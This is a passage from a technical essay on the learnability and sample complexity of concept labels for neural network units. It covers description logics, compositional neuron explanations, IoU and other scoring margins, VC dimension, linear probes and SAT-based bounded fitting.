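In 1993 Jörg-Uwe Kietz showed that learning is hard without these restrictions. If the depth of determinate rules has no fixed limit, learning them is at least as hard as deciding whether several finite automata (simple machines that read strings) all accept some common string. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the rules need not be determinate, learning them is NP-hard even at depth one with two-place relations.

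"The image contains an object that is red and moving" is a rule of this second, shallow but indeterminate kind, so even ordinary descriptions of images are hard to learn. The lists of required objects avoid this difficulty because each item is a separate yes-or-no fact about the image. EL allows only "and" and "some", but its concepts are still hard to learn. *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts* (ten Cate, Funk and colleagues, 2023) credits Kietz and later work with the result that no polynomial-time method can PAC-learn EL concepts unless RP = NP, even without an ontology.

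#### CLASSIC and the value of queries

CLASSIC is an early description logic in which a concept can state that two descriptions refer to the same thing, as in "a car whose driver is also its owner". In *The Learnability of Description Logics with Equality Constraints*, Cohen and Hirsh (1994) identified a restricted fragment of CLASSIC that is PAC-learnable in polynomial time. They also showed that, under standard complexity assumptions, a learner cannot learn the full logic efficiently from random examples alone.

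Frazier and Pitt (1996), in *Classic Learning*, proved that a learner can identify CLASSIC concepts exactly in polynomial time if it can ask both membership queries and *equivalence queries*. A membership query asks whether an input of the learner's choice belongs to the concept. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a concept and receives either confirmation or an input on which the proposal is wrong. They also proved that membership queries alone are insufficient, so efficient learning needs both kinds.

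This is encouraging for work on units, even though nobody can answer an equivalence query about a unit. That would mean checking every input. Ten Cate and colleagues explain a standard way to turn an algorithm that uses equivalence queries into a PAC learner that uses random examples and membership queries instead. An investigator can get random examples by sampling a probing set, and can answer membership queries by making new inputs and running the network on them. A version of Frazier and Pitt's method also tolerates wrong answers to membership queries, if the chance of a wrong answer is below one half. All this assumes that the language contains the target concept, and an investigator doesn't know whether that is true for a unit.

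### When the language is too narrow

Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) warned in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that a concept may be impossible to describe in an unsuitable language, and therefore impossible to learn. They proposed that programs extend their own language when this happens.

For a unit, the failure can be hard to notice, because a labelling method returns its best available answer anyway. Suppose a unit fires on 60 images of crosswalks and 40 images of pianos, and on nothing else. If the language is a word list, the best label is "crosswalk". A common score for such labels is *intersection over union*, or IoU:

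IoU = (inputs where the unit activates and the concept holds) / (inputs where at least one of these is true).

If the probing set contains no other crosswalks, the score here is 60/100 = 0.6. A unit that responds to the same crosswalks and to one image each of 40 other kinds of road marking would get the same label and score. The score shows that the label leaves something out, but not whether what it leaves out is related to crosswalks. If the language includes "or", the label "crosswalk or piano" scores 1.

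Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, measured how much such combinations help. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognize scenes, using images annotated with 1,105 concepts (scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours). They treated each pixel as a separate input and counted a neuron as active at the 0.5% of positions where its activation was highest. They built formulas by adding one concept at a time with "and", "or" and "not", and kept the ten best formulas at each step.

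The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas added little. A language limited to single concepts can hide what a neuron detects. For neuron 106, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The score rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula joined bullrings with pitches, baseball fields and several kinds of court, and excluded football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas concluded that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

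They also inspected the ten-concept formulas for 128 randomly chosen neurons. They judged that 88 of these neurons, or 69%, had learned a meaningful combination, while the other 31% fired for at least some unrelated things. The 88 fell into three groups:

- For 50 neurons, the words in the formula were related in meaning, such as several kinds of tower.
- For 28, the images had something visible in common but the words did not. One formula was "cradle or autobus or fire escape", which the researchers read as a detector of vertical rails. The annotations had no concept for vertical rails.
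- For 10, the formula narrowed a concept, as in "water or river, and not blue".

The vertical rails example shows that a formula can use "or" because the vocabulary lacks a word for what the images share. A reader who sees only the formula would think that the neuron responds to three unrelated things. The 31% figure therefore depends on the researchers' ability to spot the shared feature.

Even a formula with ten concepts gives one description for all strong activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) instead scores formulas against activations between a lower and an upper limit. A neuron that activates strongly for snow and less strongly for dog-like animals could then get a separate formula for each range.

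### When the language is too rich

The gain in IoU should be interpreted with some caution. Raising the limit on formula length keeps every shorter formula available, so the best possible score cannot fall. Mu and Andreas also chose each formula by its score on the same images they used for the reported results.

The arithmetic of IoU makes long formulas easy to extend. Suppose a formula has intersection I and union U, and we add "or C". If C covers a further a places where the neuron is active and b places where it isn't, the score becomes (I + a)/(U + b), which is an improvement whenever

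a/b > I/U.

At an IoU of 0.059, adding C raises the IoU if C brings in at least six active positions for every hundred inactive ones. The neuron is active at only 0.5% of all positions, so this is about eleven times the rate expected by chance, and the added concepts do carry information. But a concept can be included in the formula even if the neuron is inactive at about 94% of the positions it adds.

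Mu and Andreas also examined a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The basic concepts were mostly whether particular words or parts of speech appeared in either sentence. For this network, the scores kept rising even when formulas grew beyond 30 concepts. Short formulas were enough to show some simple patterns. For example, one neuron tended to fire when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and its firing favoured the answer "contradiction".

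A neuron that the researchers marked "unclear" had a much higher IoU, 0.586. Its formula required the first sentence to contain a noun and the second to avoid "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". Nearly every pair of sentences in such a collection would meet these conditions. A label that is true of every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs that activate the neuron, so a formula that explains almost nothing can score high if the neuron is often active.

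In the scene network, neurons with higher IoU tended to be active when the network was more accurate (a correlation of 0.31), but in the sentence network the correlation was −0.60. Mu and Andreas attribute this difference to the concepts available for describing neurons. In their account, simple facts about words cannot capture real inference, so the neurons that matched them best were those that relied on shortcuts.

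If formulas can be any length, the language contains every concept, as in Mitchell's count, because a formula can use "or" to join exact descriptions of any set of kinds of image. *CoSy* (2024) notes that Mu and Andreas's method requires fixing the length in advance, and that limit keeps the method from simply listing the images.

Funk and colleagues found the same problem in ALCQI(f). A fitting concept exists whenever the logic can distinguish every positive example from every negative one. A polynomial-time algorithm can always find a concept that fits as many of the examples as possible, which surprised the researchers because finding a fit is hard in simpler languages. The algorithm succeeds because the language can express whatever differences the examples happen to have. But under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can also guarantee, from a reasonable number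 of examples, that its answers will hold for new inputs. To recover that guarantee, Funk and colleagues search concepts from smallest to largest and stop at the first one that fits.

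## How many examples are needed

Eight photographs were too few to settle on a label for the street unit. The number needed depends on the size of the concept language, but often more on how rarely the unit fires. The results below assume that the inputs are drawn independently and at random from the source the label should cover. A collection of the unit's strongest activations doesn't meet this condition.

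### When a concept fits exactly

Suppose the unit fires exactly when some concept in the language C holds, and call a concept *bad* if its error is above ε. The basic PAC bound comes from calculating how likely a bad concept is to fit every example by chance.

1. On one random input, a bad concept agrees with the unit with probability below 1 − ε.
2. On m independent inputs, it agrees every time with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
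3. The language contains |C| concepts, so the chance that any bad concept survives is at most |C| · e^(−εm).
4. This chance is at most δ if

m ≥ (ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept that still fits after that many examples has an error of at most ε, so the investigator can pick any of them. For the 256 lists of street objects, with ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 171 photographs. "Crosswalk" and "road and car" might both still fit all 171, but each would be wrong on at most 5% of pictures from the same source, so they could disagree on at most 10%. With eight photographs, the formula guarantees nothing, because its upper limit on the error is 107%.

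### When no concept fits exactly

Most units probably don't match any concept exactly. A single mistake then no longer rules a concept out, because even the best one makes mistakes. The investigator has to estimate how often each concept is wrong, and estimates from a sample are imprecise. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the imprecision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of every concept in the language is within

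r = √((ln|C| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

of its true error. The concept with the lowest measured error may look better than it is by r, while the truly best concept looks worse by r. The chosen concept can therefore be up to 2r worse than the best. To keep that difference below ε, we need

m ≥ 2(ln|C| + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

Learning theorists call this *agnostic* learning, because it assumes nothing about the target. Halving ε doubles the number of examples needed in the exact case but quadruples it in the agnostic case. The table gives the numbers for ε = δ = 0.05. A token is a word or part of a word.

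| Concept language | Number of concepts | Examples if one fits exactly | Examples if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of eight street objects | 256 | 171 | 7,400 |
| English word list | 20,000 | 260 | 10,900 |
| Class hierarchy | 2 million | 350 | 14,600 |
| Pairs of those classes, joined by "and" | 2 trillion | 630 | 25,600 |
| Any 20-token sentence from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens | about 10⁹⁴ | 4,400 | 176,000 |

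The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the language's size, so a much richer language requires few extra examples. Moving from 20,000 words to two million classes multiplies the number of concepts by 100 but adds only about 90 examples in the exact case. Guaranteeing the labels of many units at once also requires few extra examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. To cover 64 neurons together, we divide δ by 64, which adds about 83 examples.

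Once the investigator has chosen a cut-off, a unit always gives the same answer for the same input, so none of the disagreement comes from random noise. This can reduce the number of examples needed below the figure in the last column. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) showed that the reduction depends on the *diameter* of the language, the largest number of inputs on which two of its concepts disagree. If the diameter is a finite number K, the requirement grows roughly as K^(1/3)/ε, leaving aside factors for δ and the complexity of the language. If the diameter is infinite, the requirement still grows as 1/ε², as Ben-David and Urner had shown in 2014.

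The larger number of examples can still be needed. Suppose a concept covers a vast number of inputs, each very rare, and the unit fires on 51% of them with no discernible pattern. The investigator will see only a few of these inputs, and remembering the unit's responses to them doesn't help predict the others. Finding out whether the unit fires on more or less than half of them takes as many examples as it would take flips to find out which way a similarly biased coin leans. "Crosswalk" and "road and car" differ on a practically unlimited number of possible pictures, so an investigator should plan for the larger number. The learner that Ben-David and colleagues use for finite diameters also memorizes its examples, so its output is not simply a concept from the language.

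### Counting distinctions instead of concepts

The formulas so far don't work for an infinite language, and they can overstate the number of examples needed if many concepts are nearly the same. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, measures a language by the distinctions its concepts can make. A language *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of dividing them into positives and negatives, one of its concepts makes that division. Its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters.

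The lists of street objects have a VC dimension of 8. Given eight images that each lack a different one of the eight objects, we can pick out any group of them by requiring exactly the objects that the other images lack. The dimension can't be 9 because nine inputs can be divided in 512 ways and there are only 256 lists. In general, d is at most log₂|C|, so even two million classes have a VC dimension of at most 20.

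Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, sets out how d determines the number of examples when some concept fits exactly. For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, every learner needs at least

max{ (d − 1)/(32ε), ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ) }

examples for some target and some source of inputs. The second of these terms also holds for larger δ. At ε = δ = 0.05 it equals 57, so no method can promise this accuracy with fewer than 57 examples, even if the language has only three concepts.

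*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a similar lower bound, and the proof shows where the ratio d/ε comes from. It uses d + 1 inputs that the language shatters. One appears with probability 1 − 4ε, and the other d, the rare inputs, share the remaining 4ε equally. Because the language allows every combination of answers, the learner can only guess the answers for rare inputs it hasn't seen, and on average half of its guesses will be wrong. To get the error down to ε, it must see about half of the rare inputs. Only a fraction 4ε of the examples are rare inputs, so the number of examples must grow in proportion to d/ε.

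The classic upper bound on the number of examples is proportional to (d · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, and any learner that returns a concept fitting the examples achieves it. Hanneke removed the factor ln(1/ε), which makes the upper bound match the lower bound up to a constant. His learner fits concepts to many overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote among them. This is less useful for labelling, since a majority vote among "crosswalk", "road and car" and other concepts may not be a concept in the language.

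### Formulas with no length limit

Description logics such as EL put no limit on the length of an expression, so they contain infinitely many concepts. In 2023, ten Cate and colleagues proved that the smallest-first search that Funk and colleagues later adopted still gives a PAC guarantee. The number of examples it needs is at most proportional to

(1/ε) · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ) · log|Σ| · s,

where Σ is the vocabulary of class and relation names and s is the size of the target concept, measured in symbols. The requirement therefore grows linearly with the size of the target and only logarithmically with the vocabulary.

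If a concept of size s fits, the search never returns anything larger, so the learner is choosing among at most (|Σ| + c)ˢ expressions, where c is a small constant that allows for the logical symbols. In the proof, the logarithm of this number, s · ln(|Σ| + c), replaces ln|C|. The learner doesn't need to know s, but an investigator who doesn't know it can't calculate in advance how many examples are needed.

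In the street example, "contains a road and contains a car" takes seven symbols: ∃, contains, Road, ⊓, ∃, contains, Car. Eight object names, one relation and three logical symbols can form about 39 million strings of up to seven symbols. For these, the basic bound gives about 410 photographs at ε = δ = 0.05, compared with 171 for lists of objects. Each further symbol adds about 50 photographs, or would add about 290 with a vocabulary of two million class names.

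Real learners can do much better than these worst-case figures. ten Cate and colleagues tested their program, SPELL, on questions about films and famous people from a large knowledge base. Each question had an EL concept as its answer. Over 20 runs, the median accuracy on new examples was 80% with five training examples, 86% with 30, and 97% with 40. It stayed at 98% from 45 to 75 examples, the most they tried.

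A language can be large even when its expressions are short. Suppose labels can mention exact numbers, as in "contains a car 1.83 metres wide". For any set of images, we can give each possible group of them its own car width, and put a car of that width in exactly the images in that group. A label with a single number can then pick out any group, so the VC dimension is infinite. An *Occam algorithm* is a learner whose possible answers are limited enough, relative to the amount of data, to guarantee that they generalize. Funk and colleagues found that their method for numerical comparisons stops being an Occam algorithm if every number counts as equally simple. For statements that count objects, such as "at least three cars", they kept the guarantee by letting the permitted numbers grow gradually with the size of the expression. The search procedure matters too, since many procedures that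 find a fitting concept lack this guarantee.

### Sentences as labels

The basic formula requires about 4,400 examples if the label can be any 20-token sentence, even if one of those sentences fits the unit exactly. A language model that writes explanations usually gets a few dozen excerpts at most. Forty excerpts are too few for a guarantee at ε = δ = 0.05 with any concept language, because even a single label fixed in advance would require 60.

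Still, 4,400 is too high in one respect, because it treats every string of 20 tokens as an equally serious candidate. Nearly all such strings are gibberish. The derivation gave every concept an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, but it works just as well with unequal shares. Suppose concept c gets the share P(c) · δ, where the values of P add up to no more than 1. The same four steps then give

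m ≥ (ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

for that concept. Statisticians call P a *prior*. A language model can provide one, because it assigns a probability to every sentence, and the term ln(1/P(c)) then replaces ln|C|.

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) measured such probabilities for sentences that ask a language model to detect hate speech. The sentences are instructions rather than labels for units, but they give an idea of how many fewer examples might be needed.

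| Sentence | Text before it | ln P | Examples at ε = δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | a short note about the task | −17.4 | 410 |
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | none | −39.6 | 850 |
| A long question listing race, religion and other grounds for hatred | a short note about the task | −83.3 | 1,700 |

Of these sentences, the one that needs the fewest examples still needs ten times as many as an explainer that sees 40 excerpts would have. If that sentence fitted 40 random examples perfectly, the formula would guarantee only that its error was below 51%.

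To use a prior this way, the investigator has to fix it before seeing the examples. The high probability that a language model gives a description after reading the excerpts therefore can't serve as P. Madras and colleagues let some of the data shape the prior, but their theorem doesn't count that part among the examples. If the prior gives the right sentence a low probability, as it may for a unit that responds to something strange, the guarantee is still valid but requires more examples. The investigator also has to choose a model to judge whether each sentence applies, and the guarantee is then about the sentence as that model applies it.

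*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to written descriptions. The test used a version of the bound that allows for mistakes. For a set of handwritten descriptions of the ImageNet classes, counting all possible token strings guaranteed an error below 45%. Using a language model as the prior lowered that limit to 32%, and the actual error on test images was 26%. Strictly, the bound holds only if CLIP's image encoder wasn't trained on the examples, which Akinwande and colleagues couldn't check because its training data isn't public.

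With less data, the guarantees are much weaker. Madras and colleagues had a few hundred examples at most, and their best bound put the error at no more than 47% for a sentence whose actual error was 11%. They report that a language-model prior with no information about the task gives no useful guarantee from fewer than about 1,000 examples.

### Why rare concepts cost more than rich languages

These bounds concern accuracy, which is a poor guide when a unit rarely fires. Researchers therefore often use other scores, and Yan and colleagues worked out the margin of error for five of them. In each case, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score of every concept is within

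r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

of its true value. The scores differ in n, the number of inputs that effectively count.

| Score | What it measures | n, for m inputs in total |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of inputs on which the unit and the concept agree | m |
| AUROC | chance that a random input with the concept activates the unit more than a random input without it | ρ(1 − ρ)m, where ρ is the share of inputs with the concept |
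| Precision | share of activating inputs that have the concept | number of activating inputs |
| Recall | share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit | number of inputs with the concept |
| IoU | inputs with both, as a share of inputs with either | number of inputs with either |

Oikarinen and colleagues use "recall" for what this table calls precision.

Dalal and colleagues used 1,370 photographs and two million classes. With those numbers, if a unit fires on 68 of the photographs (5%) and the label applies to no others, the margin is about 0.08 for accuracy but about 0.37 for IoU. If the measured IoU is 0.6, the true value could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.97. The next table shows that a smaller language would help little.

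| Concept language | Margin for accuracy (n = 1,370) | Margin for IoU (n = 68) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 2 million classes | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Pairs of those classes | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Any 20-token sentence | 0.28 | above 1 |

Cutting the language from two million classes to 20,000 words reduces the IoU margin only from 0.37 to 0.32. The accuracy margin for a language of all possible 20-token sentences is smaller than the IoU margin for a plain word list. Reducing the IoU margin for two million classes to 0.08 would take 1,370 images on which the unit fires. That requires about 27,000 images in total if the unit fires on 5% of them, and well over a million if it fires on one in a thousand. In theory, then, collecting more inputs that activate the unit helps more than trimming the list of concepts, although selecting inputs by activation would require a correction for the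 changed distribution.

Yan and colleagues checked their results with simulated units that fire on 5% of inputs. In one setting, the concept was present in 5% of inputs, and the unit fired on the concept in 3% of inputs. They drew 1,000 random samples of each size and recorded the 95th percentile of the error. As the samples grew, accuracy settled fastest, followed by AUROC, then by precision, recall and IoU, which settled at similar rates.

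In the other setting, the concept was present in only one input in a thousand and nearly always activated the unit. Accuracy again settled fastest, but AUROC and recall settled much more slowly than precision and IoU. This is because a sample of 1,000 inputs contains on average only one with the concept and about 50 that activate the unit. Although accuracy can be estimated precisely with few examples, it makes a very poor label look good here. The true accuracy is 95%, but fewer than 2% of the inputs that activate the unit have the concept.

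Yan and colleagues also simulated the search for a label. For each simulated unit, they generated 1,000 candidate concepts, with frequencies from one in ten thousand to one in ten, and selected the one with the highest measured score. The gap between its true score and the best true score among the candidates shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√m, as the theory predicts.

Results on a real network were broadly similar, with one exception. For output neurons of ResNet-50 and the classes they predict, AUROC improved much faster with more images than in the simulations. The researchers suggest this is because training shaped these neurons to separate exactly those classes. Neurons inside a network don't have this advantage. When the researchers labelled one of them using probing sets of 100 to 50,000 images, the labels included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage".

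The bounds may be looser than necessary, since they treat the concepts as unrelated. "Crosswalk" and "road marking" overlap heavily, so if the measured score of one is misleading, the other's probably is too. Yan and colleagues note that a bound that accounted for such relations might be tighter for a particular set of concepts.

### Searching for the direction as well

All these numbers apply to a unit that the investigator has already chosen. If the investigator also searches a million sparse-autoencoder features for the one that best matches a concept, there are a million times as many possible feature-concept pairs as concepts. In the exact case at ε = 0.05, this adds only about 280 to the number of examples needed.

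The search space is much larger for a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses a direction in activation space, and a cut-off along it, to separate inputs with a concept from inputs without it. There are infinitely many directions, so we have to use the VC dimension, which is k + 1 in a space of k dimensions. To show that it is at least k + 1, we can take the origin and one point at distance 1 along each axis. We give each axis a weight of +1 if its point should be positive and −1 if it should be negative. We then add +½ to every point's weighted sum if the origin should be positive, or −½ if it should be negative. These choices produce every possible division of the k + 1 points.

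Linear probes on 5,376-dimensional activations have a VC dimension of 5,377, compared with at most 20 for two million classes applied to a fixed unit. A guarantee at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 requires at least 3,360 examples for some input distributions, by the lower bound that Hanneke describes. The general upper bound for Occam algorithms that ten Cate and colleagues quote is several million examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, a probe can typically fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit on the training examples is no evidence that the direction represents the concept.

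*Before the Choice* (2026) reports overfitting in probes on activations of exactly this size. One control score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. A researcher who stopped at 218 might have concluded that the model barely represented the information. *The Probe Paradigm*, a theoretical study of probes on generative models, proves that probing has significant limitations in the worst case.

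Many real cases are much easier than the worst case. Akinwande and colleagues compared written descriptions with a linear probe on CLIP's features, using 20 training images for each of ten kinds of object. The probe made no mistakes on the training images and was wrong on 3.8% of the test images, while the descriptions were wrong on 13.8%. Yet the bound for the descriptions guaranteed an error below 63%, while the bound for the probe was 259%, which guarantees nothing. The probe probably did better because CLIP's features already separate these objects well, but only the test images could show that it was better.

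## Searching for a concept that fits the examples

The sample-size bounds assume that the learner can find a concept that fits, however long that takes. With 256 lists of street objects, a program can test them all. With millions of classes and several ways to combine them it can't, and the difficulty depends on which question it has to answer:

- Does any concept in the language fit?
- Does a concept of at most a given size fit?
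- Which concept is right about the most examples?

Finding the concept that fits the most examples is at least as hard as finding out whether any concept fits them all, because the concept that fits the most will fit all of them whenever that is possible.

### Does any concept fit?

This is easy to check for lists of required objects. A program collects the objects that all the positive images share and looks for a negative image that contains all of them. If there is one, no list fits. For richer languages, *Learning Description Logic Concepts* (2019) and later papers show how the difficulty depends on the connectives and the background knowledge. In the table, "undecidable" means that no program can always stop with the right answer.

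| Concept language | Background knowledge | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of required objects | none | polynomial time |
| ALC, with or without counting, reversed relations and numbers | none, and all facts are listed | polynomial time |
| EL | none, or an EL ontology | exponential time |
| ALC with both counting and reversed relations | an ontology in the same language | exponential time |
| ALC, alone or with one of these two additions | an ontology in the same language | nondeterministic exponential time, thought to be harder still |
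| ELI, which is EL with reversed relations | an ELI ontology | undecidable |
| EL or ELI | an ALC ontology | undecidable |

It may seem odd that EL is harder than ALC when there is no ontology, since ALC can express more. The reason is that ALC has "or". A program can sort all the individuals by their class names, then keep splitting any group whose members are related to different groups, until nothing more splits. If a positive and a negative example end up in the same group, no ALC concept can separate them. Otherwise, for each positive example i and negative example j, the program can build an expression Cᵢⱼ that holds of i and not of j. It then combines them:

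(C₁₁ and C₁₂ and …) or (C₂₁ and C₂₂ and …) or …

Each bracket covers one positive example and excludes every negative one, so the whole expression fits.

EL has no "or", so a single description must cover all the positive examples. The standard method finds what they share by matching up their objects in every possible combination, taking one object from each example. Ten images with ten objects each give 10¹⁰ combinations.

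An ontology makes the search harder for ALC because it treats unstated facts as unknown, so the program has to consider every situation compatible with the listed facts. Suppose a database lists two papers by one author and one paper by another. "Wrote at least two papers" separates the first author from the second. But "wrote at most one paper" does not separate the second from the first, because the second author may have written papers that the database omits.

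Simple ontologies cause little trouble for EL concepts. Ten Cate and colleagues use a method that adds the relevant inferred facts to the examples in polynomial time, so the program can then ignore the ontology. For the street photographs, it would label every image with a crosswalk as also containing a road marking. The method can handle a class hierarchy like the one Dalal and colleagues used, so the undecidable cases don't affect that kind of labelling.

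### Does a small concept fit?

A concept that merely describes the positive examples one by one is useless as a label, so investigators usually want a short one. Finding the shortest is hard even when the concept is just a list of objects. In the street example, a fitting list can include only crosswalk, road and car, and it must include something that each negative image lacks. Image 5 lacks a crosswalk and a car, image 6 lacks a crosswalk and a road, and images 7 and 8 lack all three. "Crosswalk" alone rules out every negative image, while a list without it needs both "road" and "car". With thousands of objects and images, this becomes the *hitting set* problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is to choose as few items as possible so that each of many given sets contains at least one chosen item.

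In 2025, Funk and colleagues proved that the size-limited problem is NP-complete for ALC and for every part of ALC that has "some" or "all". This is true even with one positive example, one negative example, one class name and two relations. Their proof hides a hitting set problem inside the negative example:

1. The negative example contains one path for each set, with one step for each item.
2. A concept describes a route along a path. At each step the route can go straight on or take a detour, which makes the concept one symbol longer.
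3. The positive example has a path that allows every detour. On the path for a given set, the detours are missing at the items that belong to the set.
4. To exclude the negative example, the route must therefore take a detour at some member of every set.

The shortest fitting concept therefore gives the smallest hitting set. For the sets {1, 3} and {2, 4}, items 1 and 2 are enough to hit both, and the matching concept has eight symbols.

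Limiting the size of the concept makes the search harder for ALC without an ontology, where the problem goes from polynomial time to NP-complete. A size limit makes the search easier for EL, because it rules out the enormously long concepts that may otherwise be needed to fit the examples. It also makes the ELI problem, which is otherwise undecidable, solvable in exponential time.

### Trying the smallest concepts first

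*SAT solvers* often make NP-complete problems manageable in practice. These programs take a set of yes-or-no variables and rules about them, and either find values that satisfy every rule or prove that none exist. *Bounded fitting*, ten Cate and colleagues' smallest-first search, uses a SAT solver to check whether any concept of size 1 fits the examples, then size 2, and so on until one does.

Their paper illustrates this with three examples written in letters. With A as "artist", B as "baker" and r as "admires", they become:

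- Person 1 (positive) is an artist and a baker, and admires herself.
- Person 2 (positive) is an artist who admires a baker.
- Person 3 (negative) admires someone about whom nothing else is known.

If size is the number of class and relation names, the search first tries "anyone", "artist", "baker" and "admires someone". "Anyone" and "admires someone" wrongly include person 3, and "baker" misses person 2. "Artist" fits, so the search stops.

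Now add person 4, a negative example who is an artist and admires nobody. "Artist" no longer fits, and neither do the other three, so the search moves on to size 2. Of the six different concepts with two names, two fit: "an artist who admires someone" and "someone who admires a baker". The program returns whichever the solver finds first. (The paper marks the person being admired as the third example, apparently a misprint, since "admires someone" would then fit at size 1 in both rounds.)

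The program encodes the question for a SAT solver using variables that represent which symbol is at each position of the expression, how the positions connect, and whether the part of the expression at a position is true of a given individual. Rules then constrain these variables so that, for example, an "and" is true exactly when both its parts are. The last rules require the whole expression to be true of every positive example and false of every negative one.

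The number of rules can be very large. One benchmark on cancer-causing chemicals has 19,221 individuals and 133 class names, and a search for four-symbol concepts needs more than 10 million rules just to handle the class names. Funk and colleagues noticed that only 105 combinations of class names occur in the data. By writing rules for these combinations, they cut the number to 209,628.

#### Why bounded fitting generalizes

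An Occam algorithm has a precise definition. Suppose some concept of size s fits the m examples, and let Σ be the vocabulary. The concepts that the algorithm might return in such cases must have a VC dimension of at most

p(s, |Σ|) · m^α,

where p is a polynomial and α is less than 1. The range of possible answers may therefore grow with the data, but more slowly than the data does. Bounded fitting meets this condition easily for EL and ALC. It never returns anything larger than s, so m doesn't matter and α can be 0. A learner that joins descriptions of its positive examples with "or" fails, because each new example can make its answer longer.

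Bounded fitting always finds a fit if there is one, but it runs forever if there isn't. An investigator can set a time limit, or run a second program that checks whether any fit exists. Funk and colleagues adapted the method to look for approximate fits, which suits units that match no concept exactly. At each size, the adapted method uses the solver to look for a concept that gets at least a certain number of examples right, and raises that number until the solver finds none. It then moves to the next size. If stopped early, it returns the best concept so far.

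### Why extreme fits can fail to generalize

Instead of the smallest concept that fits, a learner could return the most specific one, the most general one, or the shallowest, meaning the one with the least nesting of "some" and "all". For EL, ten Cate and colleagues proved that no polynomial number of examples is always enough for a learner that consistently makes any one of these three choices, even with unlimited computing time.

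To illustrate their proof for the most general fit, suppose a unit responds to a chain of 20 linked objects, each both red and round. If we pick one of the two properties for each object, we get 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, such as "red, red, round, …". For each sequence, there is a negative example such that the most general concept excluding that example is "a chain with exactly this sequence of properties".

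Suppose all the inputs come from this collection of negative examples, each equally likely. After 10,000 examples, the most general fit requires only a chain for each sequence the learner has seen. It wrongly includes every negative example the learner hasn't seen, which is at least 99% of the collection.

In 2025, Funk and colleagues extended the theorem to ALC and most of its parts. A slight adaptation of their construction shows what goes wrong with the shallowest fit. Each item has a serial number, spelled out in 20 links of two kinds, and a separate chain of a third kind of link. The unit responds to items whose chain has 21 links, and all other items have chains of 20. Each serial number appears on two items, one with each chain length, so there are about two million items.

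Describing a serial number takes 20 levels of nesting and describing the longer chain takes 21, so a learner that prefers shallow concepts will memorize serial numbers if it can. In a sample of 1,000 items, there is a good chance that no serial number appears on both types of item, so a list of the positive serial numbers fits perfectly. But no concept with 20 levels can distinguish two items that share a serial number, so the learner is wrong about one item in every pair, an error of 50%.

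There are two exceptions. In the language with only "some" and "or", the most specific fit has the guarantee because it is exactly the concept a bounded-fitting learner returns. The same is true of the most general fit in the language with only "all" and "and".

Choosing "crosswalk, road and car" as the narrowest fit for the street unit is still safe in this respect, because with only 256 possible lists, any list that fits enough examples is probably accurate. The theorem matters when concepts can be long enough to record details of individual examples.

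### The concept that fits best

When no concept fits exactly, the goal is to find the best approximate fit. In 2026, Funk and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm that does this for ALC with counting, reversed relations and numbers. It first sorts individuals into groups whose members the language can't tell apart, as before. If a group contains five positive examples and two negative ones, the algorithm includes the whole group and accepts two errors. It then builds an expression that covers exactly the included groups.

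Cryptography explains why such a fast algorithm can't also guarantee good answers for new inputs. If it needed only polynomially many examples, it could efficiently learn any formula made of "and", "or" and "not". In 1994, Kearns and Valiant showed that such a learner would break standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the security of RSA encryption. These hardness results rest on cryptographic assumptions like this one, on P ≠ NP, or on RP ≠ NP. They don't rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the logic problem 3-SAT. OpenAI's AI refuted that conjecture in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

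The best-fit algorithm also does badly in practice. Funk and colleagues compared it with bounded fitting, EvoLearner, which improves concepts by simulated evolution, and TDL, which builds them from decision trees. They trained each program on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The scores below are average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the test data, with the average concept size in brackets.

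| Data set | Bounded fitting | EvoLearner | TDL | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 0.73 (6) | 0.71 (6) | 0.62 (880) | 0.56 (4,716) |
| Hepatitis | 0.81 (5) | 0.77 (5) | 0.83 (1,437) | 0.53 (53,270) |
| Lymphography | 0.83 (10) | 0.84 (17) | 0.82 (112) | 0.74 (331) |
| Mammographic | 0.81 (9) | 0.78 (3) | 0.69 (5,781) | 0.76 (1,925) |
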